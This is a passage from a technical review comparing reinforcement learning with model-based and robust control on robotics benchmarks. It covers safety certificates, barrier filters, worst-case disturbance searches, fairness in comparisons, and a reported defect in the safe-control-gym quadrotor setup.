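| Quadrotors | 52 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Running robots | 13 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

Adding the filter barely reduced return on the cart-pole and quadrotors. On the running robots, it reduced the average return of the ordinary SAC policies from 7,267 to 543 because it kept the robots slow.

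Training with the filter did not solve this problem. The certificates are valid, but the larger safety margins they required lowered the return. On Walker, the filtered SAC policies broke the speed limit on 2.4% of steps during the original evaluation, but the violations were spread over so many episodes that 80% were unsafe in the certification test. A margin two to four times as large reduced the share of unsafe episodes to 0.1%, but the return fell from 2,546 to 318 and the robot barely ran. On HalfCheetah, 28% of episodes were unsafe before the margin was adjusted, and making them safe lowered the return from 2,710 to 1,878.

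On the corridor task, where the robot must turn before it can push away from a wall, none of the five filtered SAC policies passed at any margin, but three of the five filtered PPO policies did. The task was also difficult without a filter, and only three of the ten penalty and Lagrangian policies passed. On the task where the robot circles inside a square, all ten filtered policies passed with no margin.

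### When conditions change after the test

A certificate applies only to the starting states, disturbances and machine used in the test. In the running example, the earlier policy that aims at x = 0.95 would pass with a = 1.1, but would break the limit on almost every step if wear raised a to 1.2. Likewise, Kushwaha and Biron certified, at normal mass, the same 3D quadrotor policies that broke the altitude limit with 5% extra mass. The tests were simulated, so even the original certificates cover the simulator and not a physical quadrotor.

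An engineer can include expected changes in the test. Kushwaha and Biron chose the condition for each episode at random from six, including a delay, a steady downward force, and a mass 5% above or below normal. With suitable margins, 19 of 20 filtered SAC policies on the quadrotors passed. None passed on the cart-pole, where a one-step delay caused violations in almost every episode.

The bound then applies to the average over the six conditions. On the 3D quadrotors, up to 16% of the episodes with extra mass remained unsafe, but these unsafe episodes add at most about 2.7 percentage points to the average. If the machine might carry the extra mass all day, the engineer should test that condition separately.

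Showing that a risk is very low also takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one episode in 1,000 is unsafe takes 2,995 episodes without a violation. For fewer than one in a million, it takes about three million.

### Searching for the worst disturbance

Random episodes are a poor way to find a rare but damaging sequence of disturbances. A worst-case search looks for one directly. For a frozen controller in the running example, it would solve

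maximise max over k of |x(k)|, subject to |w(k)| ≤ 0.05 and 1.05 ≤ a ≤ 1.15

On a machine with a = 1.1, the policy u = 0.16 − 0.3x steers the state toward x = 0.80, and each step removes a fifth of any deviation. If the gusts are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.05 and 0.05, the state exceeds 1 on fewer than one step in a million, so the test would almost certainly find no violation in 300 episodes of 100 steps. But a steady wind of 0.05, still within the permitted range, pushes the state past 1 at the eighth step and toward 1.05. A search finds this at once, because pushing in the same direction at every step causes the largest deviation.

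The search for the worst disturbances is harder with a neural policy and a nonlinear machine. If the simulator is differentiable, an optimiser can start from many different disturbance sequences and follow the gradient of the largest violation with respect to the disturbances. Donti and colleagues also ran worst-case searches against trained policies in their adversarial tests.

A search can miss the worst sequence, just as a trained adversary can, so finding no violation does not by itself prove that none exists. Nor does finding a violation show how often it will occur. The steady wind in the example would almost never occur if gusts were independent, but it is quite likely outdoors, so the engineer has to correct the assumed wind, redesign the policy if necessary, and repeat the binomial test with new episodes.

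## Head-to-head results on control benchmarks

An engineer can use a certificate to judge whether a controller is safe enough, but finding out whether another method would have done better requires comparing them on the same task. Such comparisons are easy to get wrong because a learned policy usually trains for millions of steps on the test task, while the model-based controller often uses hand-tuned gains, perhaps chosen for a different task.

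### What makes a comparison fair

Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, looked for such imbalances in quadrotor trajectory tracking, where many researchers regarded reinforcement learning as the best method. They compared reinforcement learning with geometric control, which computes the control inputs from a formula. One feedback loop turns the position error into a desired acceleration, and a second tilts the vehicle so that its thrust produces that acceleration.

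They argue that a fair comparison gives both controllers the same access to the objective that scores them, data from the test task, and the future reference trajectory. They found four earlier studies that compared a learned policy with a geometric controller. All four optimised only the policy for the objective. None tuned the geometric controller on moving trajectories, and three gave it no information about the future trajectory. Three of the four policies also trained without moving trajectories or future information, so the imbalance in these two respects was smaller than it may seem.

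The running example shows why the future reference matters. Suppose the state has to follow a target that rises by 0.05 per step. A controller given only the current target r(k) can apply u = r(k) − 1.1x, but the state then reaches each target one step late and is always 0.05 behind. No choice of feedback gain makes up for the missing information. A controller given the next target can apply u = r(k+1) − 1.1x and has no error.

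Kunapuli and colleagues compared a geometric controller with a PPO policy on a simulated quadrotor with a rigid arm. The task was to move the tip of the arm along smooth, looping curves. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the geometric controller's eight gains with an automatic search, using the same reward and random trajectories they used to train the policy. Both controllers received the next ten points of the reference. The table shows how the average position error changed when the researchers removed one advantage at a time.

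| Access | Geometric control | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, task data and future reference | 0.136 m | 0.118 m |
| Gains tuned by hand | 0.167 m | – |
| Tuned or trained on hovering only | 0.153 m | 0.172 m |
| No future reference | 0.318 m | 0.406 m |
| Integral term instead of future reference | 0.350 m | – |

With full access, the geometric controller's error was 15% larger than PPO's. Without the future reference it was 2.7 times as large, so a study that withheld this information from the geometric controller alone would have found a large advantage for reinforcement learning. Tuning by hand or on the wrong task increased the error much less. PPO also depended heavily on the right information, and training only on hovering worsened its performance more than the geometric controller's.

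### What remained of the lead

On a plain quadrotor without the arm, PPO had a clearer advantage. Its average position error over 1,000 trials was 0.119 m, compared with 0.158 m for geometric control, and its heading error was 0.27 radians, compared with 0.48. It also earned more reward, 14.2 against 13.4 out of a possible 15. With the arm attached, geometric control earned slightly more (13.8 against 13.6). Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that geometric control does better on the reward, but their figures support this only for the vehicle with the arm.

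These averages combine the error while returning to the path with the error that remains afterwards. Each trial started up to half a metre off the path along each axis. PPO returned to the path faster but kept a small permanent offset, while the geometric controller took longer and ended up closer. The comparison therefore depends on trial length, and longer trials would have favoured the geometric controller.

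The difference matters most when time is short. In another test, the vehicle had to catch a thrown ball with the end of its arm. With about two seconds to do so, PPO caught 99% of the balls and geometric control caught 97%. With 1.09 seconds, PPO caught all of them and geometric control caught 37%. The geometric controller steers the vehicle's centre of mass instead of the arm, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because a PPO policy that observed only the centre of mass still caught 75%. Kunapuli and colleagues therefore suspect that the controller's two-loop structure limits its agility.

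Two further tests introduced modelling error. In the first, mass, inertia and thrust each varied by up to 20% from nominal. A PPO policy trained without variation had a position error of 0.124 m, and one trained on the same 20% range had an error of 0.119 m. Geometric control had an error of 0.163 m when tuned without variation and 0.161 m when tuned on the 20% range. Both methods' position errors were close to those on the nominal quadrotor, although geometric control lost more reward. Tuning for a wider range of 40% helped PPO slightly but made geometric control worse (0.216 m), probably because its eight gains cannot adapt to so many different vehicles.

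The second test added motors that respond with a delay and have limited thrust. This reversed the ranking for controllers designed without these effects. PPO's error rose to 0.856 m, about seven times its earlier value, while the geometric controller's rose to 0.234 m. The policy had apparently learned to switch abruptly between extreme inputs, which only ideal motors can follow. When training and tuning included the motor effects, PPO was again slightly ahead, with 0.164 m against 0.183 m.

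A learned policy can tolerate wrong parameter values and still fail completely when the simulator leaves out a physical effect. The tests compared reinforcement learning with well-tuned classical control, not with robust control, and ran only in simulation. Neither controller had state limits or a bound on the modelling error.

### A wrong pole length and noisy inputs

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for methods from both control and reinforcement learning. It simulates a cart-pole and simplified quadrotors. Unlike earlier reinforcement learning benchmarks, it also supplies the equations of motion and the constraints in symbolic form, which model-based controllers need.

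One comparison on the cart-pole tested robustness by changing the length of the pole and by adding random noise to the input. The model-based controllers were a linear-quadratic regulator and GP-MPC, a predictive controller that corrects its model with a Gaussian process and tightens its constraints where the model is uncertain. The learned controllers were ordinary PPO, PPO trained with random pole lengths, and RAP, which trains a policy against a population of adversaries that disturb its inputs.

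A wrong pole length affected the two model-based controllers less than the learned policies. Randomising the length made PPO more robust, but not as robust as the model-based controllers. RAP coped well with input noise, which it was trained to handle, but less well with a wrong pole length. Yuan and colleagues suggest that even an inexact model helps a controller generalise across similar systems.

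Under input noise, the model-based controllers had no such advantage. GP-MPC may have performed poorly because it updated its input less often than the others to save computing time, which let more noise accumulate between updates. The noise test therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the update rate.

The benchmark also showed that using a model reduces the amount of data a controller needs. Before any learning, and with badly overestimated parameters in its initial model, GP-MPC performed as well as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It reached its best performance with roughly a tenth of the data they needed, or less. It also needed far fewer examples than PPO with a learned safety layer to reduce constraint violations, although the two were about equally safe in the end.

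These comparisons are only partly fair by the standard of Kunapuli and colleagues. The controllers did not all optimise the same objective, and Yuan and colleagues say that thorough tuning was beyond the scope of their work. They published the robustness results as curves from a single task. The results are reasonable evidence that a model helps a controller cope with a wrong parameter, but not of how much it helps.

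### A defect in the benchmark

Later users of safe-control-gym could get misleading safety figures without noticing. Kushwaha and Biron found that the software silently replaces the starting states a user configures for the quadrotor with its own defaults. About a third of episodes on the 2D quadrotor, and two thirds on the 3D one, then begin outside the angle limit, a violation no controller can prevent. The default figure-eight path for the 3D quadrotor also exceeds the speed limit on 41% of its steps, so a controller that tracked it perfectly would count as unsafe.

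The corrected study restored safe starting states, scaled down the path, and had to repeat every experiment from earlier versions of the paper. It lists several claims that its results no longer support. The 2021 cart-pole tests are not affected, because the defect concerns only the quadrotor. For other published violation rates on these quadrotor tasks, a reader has to check which starting states the experiment used.

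Kushwaha and Biron used the corrected benchmark to compare their barrier filter with two forms of learned safety under conditions absent from training. The table gives the percentage of episodes that broke a limit covered by the filter. Each cell lists results for SAC with the filter, with a violation penalty, and with a Lagrange multiplier, in that order. The downward force was 3% of the quadrotor's weight.

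| Task | 5% heavier | 5% lighter | Downward force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D quadrotor, tracking | 11 / 8 / 37 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 2 |
| 3D quadrotor, stabilisation | 100 / 65 / 100 | 26 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 3D quadrotor, tracking | 100 / 73 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 16 / 0 |

The filter prevented all safety violations under the downward force, where ordinary SAC was unsafe in up to 69% of episodes. When the mass changed, the simple penalty did at least as well as the filter on every task, probably because it made the policy stay farther from all the limits, though with a lower return (192 against 213 on 3D tracking). The filter acts only near a limit, which was too late for the heavier quadrotor.

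With a better model, the filter would have prevented more unsafe episodes on the lighter quadrotor. When Kushwaha and Biron replaced the filter's learned model with the nominal physical one, the share of unsafe episodes in 3D stabilisation fell from 26% to 4%.

### Tube MPC on a tank system

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) report the most striking result against robust control in *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control*. They simulated a quadruple tank, a standard laboratory process in which two pumps control the water levels in four connected tanks. In each trial, they changed the system's coefficients slightly, varying the effect of the pumps by up to 2%, and added Gaussian noise to every level at every step. A trial lasted up to 500 steps and failed as soon as a level left its permitted range.

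Each controller was tested in 10,000 trials. PPO and the proposed learned controller, which solves a small quadratic program with learned coefficients, were trained with domain randomization on the same perturbations.

| Controller | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| Nominal MPC | 82.6% |
| Tube MPC, size 0.05 | 81.9% |
| Tube MPC, size 0.1 | 82.1% |
| Tube MPC, size 0.2 | 82.5% |
| Tube MPC, size 0.3 | 100% |
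| Scenario MPC | 16.4% |
| PPO, largest network | 1.3% |
| Learned quadratic program, largest version | 1.4% |

Tube MPC appeared to give no protection, but its guarantee did not apply because it requires a bound that the disturbance never exceeds, and Gaussian noise has none. Lu and colleagues tried four preset tube sizes instead of basing the tube on the actual size of the disturbances, which might have left no feasible plan.

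All four sizes were too small. If 0.1 is the variance of the noise, as the notation suggests, its standard deviation is about 0.32, so the largest preset size, 0.3, is less than one standard deviation. If that size is read as a limit on the noise in each tank, the noise exceeds it in at least one of the four tanks on 81% of steps. Even if 0.1 is the standard deviation, the noise exceeds 0.3 at some point in more than 99% of 500-step trials. The smallest size does not cover even the errors in the coefficients, which can shift a level by about 0.06 in one step when the tanks are at the top of their starting range.

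A tube that is far too small hardly changes the plan, which explains why three of the four versions failed about as often as nominal MPC. The target levels came from the whole permitted range, so a controller often had to hold a level close to a limit, and noise soon pushed the level past it. PPO received a large penalty for every violation in training, so it could learn to stay further from the limits.

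It is unclear whether a correctly sized tube would have worked. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.32, so a bound of four standard deviations would be about 1.3, and the noise would stay within it throughout 88% of trials. Starting levels ranged from 0 to 16, so a tube of that size might leave room for a plan. But every trial already failed with a tube of 0.3, which may point to a problem with the solver or the implementation.

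The results on two other systems strengthen this suspicion. Tube MPC failed in every trial on a cart-pole and on a double integrator, a simple model of a mass under a force. In the same trials, nominal MPC failed only 19% of the time on the cart-pole and 36% on the double integrator. On each system, tube MPC had identical failure rates and average costs for all four tube sizes. A working controller would behave at least slightly differently with a tube six times as large. One explanation is that the solver found no plan and the software then applied the same default input each time.

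Scenario MPC was also at a disadvantage because its plans covered only three sampled values of each of the two coefficient matrices and of the noise. PPO trained for 5,000 rounds on batches of 100,000 simulated steps from the same distribution as the test. In Kunapuli and colleagues' terms, the two methods had very unequal access to task data.

The learned controllers' advantage also depended on the system. On the double integrator, PPO failed in 30% to 32% of trials and scenario MPC failed in 30%.

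Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a robust MPC designed for the task might do better, and describe their evidence as neither exhaustive nor conclusive. In their experiment, PPO kept failures near 1% under unbounded noise, and it needed a simulator with the right disturbances but no further analysis. It chose each input in about a millisecond on a graphics card, whereas tube MPC took about two seconds and scenario MPC about five on a processor core. An engineer who does not want to size a tube or derive a bound may reasonably value these advantages. But the experiment does not show that tube MPC fails when its assumptions hold.

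### Predicting whether learning will help

These comparisons take a lot of computation because the engineer has to tune and train a policy before finding out whether it was worth the effort. Schulte and colleagues propose a test that needs only a model and recorded data. It produces two scores, and an engineer should consider reinforcement learning only if both are high.

The knowledge advantage measures how much a controller could gain from knowing the modelling error. The test first identifies a disturbance set that explains the recorded data, then draws random disturbance sequences from it. It runs two predictive controllers on each sequence. The nominal one plans as if there were no disturbance, and the oracle knows the entire sequence in advance. If their costs are c_nom and c_oracle, the score is the average of

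1 − c_oracle/c_nom

over many starting states and sequences. A score near 0 means that even perfect knowledge would barely help, so the existing model is good enough.

A high knowledge advantage alone does not mean that learning will help. Suppose the cost in the running example is x², the state starts at zero, and the gusts are random. The nominal controller applies u = −1.1x, which leaves the state equal to the latest gust. The oracle cancels every gust and has zero cost, so the knowledge advantage is 1. But a policy cannot learn to predict random gusts.

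The learnability score covers this case. It comes from the dependence test described earlier. Let D be the measured dependence of the model's error on the preceding state and input, and q the level that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. The score is

max(0, (D − q)/(1 − q))

The two cart-pole scores given earlier follow from this formula. With random noise, D was about 0.097 and q about 0.101, which gives a score of 0. With the unmodelled friction and uneven track, D was about 0.99 and q about 0.37, which gives a score of 0.98.

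Schulte and colleagues then trained PPO and SAC on five problems, with five runs of each, to check the test's predictions. The table gives the average cost of nominal MPC and of the better learning algorithm. Lower is better, and costs are comparable only within a row. The test skips the learnability score when the knowledge advantage is already low.

| Problem | Knowledge advantage | Learnability | MPC cost | Best learned cost |
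|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, noise on the speed | 0.11 | – | 101.4 | 103.5 (SAC) |
| Cart-pole, noise on all states | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 (SAC) |
| Cart-pole, unmodelled track force | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 (SAC) |
| Chemical reactor, wrong reaction rates | 0.003 | – | 1332.1 | 1345.5 (PPO) |
| 2D quadrotor, unmodelled ground effect | 0.04 | – | 4.07 | 4.59 (PPO) |

On four of the problems, none of the better algorithm's five runs had a lower cost than MPC. On the third problem, where the error was large and learnable, all five SAC runs had a lower cost than MPC. PPO diverged on that problem, so a high score does not guarantee that every learning algorithm will succeed.

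All five predictions were correct, but only one favoured learning. The margins were also small, with the best learned policy's cost 1% to 13% higher than MPC's on four problems and 8% lower on the fifth. On the four problems where MPC did better, the test took between a seventh and a twenty-first of the time needed to tune and train the policies.

Schulte and colleagues tuned MPC on the nominal system, without the disturbances, but trained the policies with disturbances, which makes MPC's wins more convincing. On the quadrotor, however, they trained the policies on a specially shaped reward instead of the quadratic cost used to compare the controllers, which may account for part of the policies' deficit.

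MPC's defeat is weak evidence about robust or adaptive control. The unmodelled force could reach about 2.9 N, compared with a motor limit of 10 N. It was a matched error, meaning that it acted on the cart exactly as the motor did. An L1 controller added to MPC might have cancelled much of it without any training, but the comparison did not include one.

### The break-even model error

Earlier comparisons suggest that the choice between MPC and reinforcement learning depends on the size of the modelling error. According to Schulte and colleagues, Koryakovskiy and colleagues found in 2017 that nonlinear MPC was better on a cart with a pendulum as long as the designer could remove the error by identifying the system's parameters. When this was not possible, reinforcement learning did better once the error was large enough. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that the two methods performed about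 equally on adaptive cruise control when model errors were small, and that reinforcement learning did better when they were large.

The model error at which a trained policy and a model-based controller break even can be surprisingly large, because feedback corrects much of the error. In the running example, with a cost of x² + u² and no limits, a controller designed for a = 1.15 has a cost less than 0.4% above the optimum when the true value is a = 1.1. The extra cost reaches 2% only when the design value is off by about 0.12, more than twice the assumed error of 0.05. If a trained policy's cost is 2% above the optimum, the model-based controller therefore performs better at every error smaller than about 0.12.

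A break-even point for cost does not show whether a controller stays within safety limits, though. The same error in *a* that adds less than 0.4% to the cost pushes the policy that aims for *x* = 1 over the limit. Since Schulte and colleagues compare costs, and their MPC controller plans without margins, a low knowledge advantage does not show that the model is good enough for a task with hard limits.

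### Drone racing and other hardware

The best-known hardware result in favour of reinforcement learning comes from drone racing. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), Yunlong Song and colleagues reported that a learned policy outperformed optimal control. On a real drone, the learned policy reached 108 km/h and accelerations of more than 12 times gravity.

They attribute the result more to the objective than to the algorithm. The usual optimal controller plans a path and then tracks it. When the drone behaves differently from the model, the planned path may no longer be worth following, but the controller still steers back to it. Reinforcement learning can directly reward progress through the gates, and domain randomization prepares the policy for errors in the model.

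This complicates the demand for equal objectives. In Kunapuli and colleagues' tests, the task is to follow a given path, so both controllers can optimise the same tracking reward. In a race, the path is only a means to a fast lap. Forcing the learned policy to track a path would make the comparison more equal, but it would also remove the advantage that matters in practice. Racing performance is also different from worst-case safety, and the learned policy was compared with optimal control, not a robust design.

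Other hardware tests offer less direct evidence. Lu and colleagues tested their learned controller on a one-tenth-scale car that had to enter and hold a drift. It succeeded and performed about as well as earlier neural policies, but they did not run a predictive controller on the same car for comparison. Cheng and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison in their tests on a two-link arm, where SAC was about as robust with randomised training as with L1 augmentation.

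### Results by type of mismatch

No method performed best in every comparison, and the type of mismatch explains much of the difference. The last column describes the model-based controllers, because many of them made no allowance for modelling error.

| Mismatch | Comparison | Better result | Model-based side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pole length | Yuan and colleagues | Model-based control | Nominal regulator; predictive control with learned margins |
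| Noise on the input | Yuan and colleagues | No advantage for model-based control | Same |
| Mass, inertia and thrust off by up to 20% | Kunapuli and colleagues | PPO, 0.119 m against 0.161 m | Tuned geometric control |
| Motor effects missing from the design | Kunapuli and colleagues | Geometric control, 0.234 m against 0.856 m | Tuned geometric control |
| Random noise on the states | Schulte and colleagues | MPC, by 2% to 6% | Nominal MPC |
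| Wrong reaction rates | Schulte and colleagues | MPC, by 1% | Nominal MPC |
| Unmodelled force that depends on the state | Schulte and colleagues | SAC, by 8% | Nominal MPC |
| Small coefficient errors and Gaussian noise | Lu and colleagues | PPO, 1.3% failures against 16.4% or more | Scenario MPC; tube MPC without a valid bound |
| Mass off by 5% | Kushwaha and Biron | Violation penalty | Barrier filter with a calibrated margin |
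| Steady downward force | Kushwaha and Biron | Barrier filter | Same |
| Worst disturbance within a known bound | Donti and colleagues | Robust LQR and corrected policies, which stayed stable | Robust LQR with a valid bound |

Most rows compare reinforcement learning with model-based control in general. The geometric controller, the regulator and nominal MPC tolerate some error because they use feedback, but their designers did not specify an uncertainty set. Their results therefore do not show that reinforcement learning beats robust control, or that beating reinforcement learning requires worst-case design.

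GP-MPC and the barrier filter come closer, since both keep a margin for modelling error. But they estimate that margin from data, and the filter's data did not include a 5% change in mass. Tube MPC is a robust method, but Lu and colleagues tested it under conditions that violated its assumptions.

Only the experiments by Donti and colleagues test robust control under the conditions it assumes, because every disturbance stayed within the bound used for the design. But they measured stability and control cost, and only in simulation. No comparison in the table gives a robust controller a valid bound and then counts how often it and a learned policy given the same information break hard limits on a real machine.
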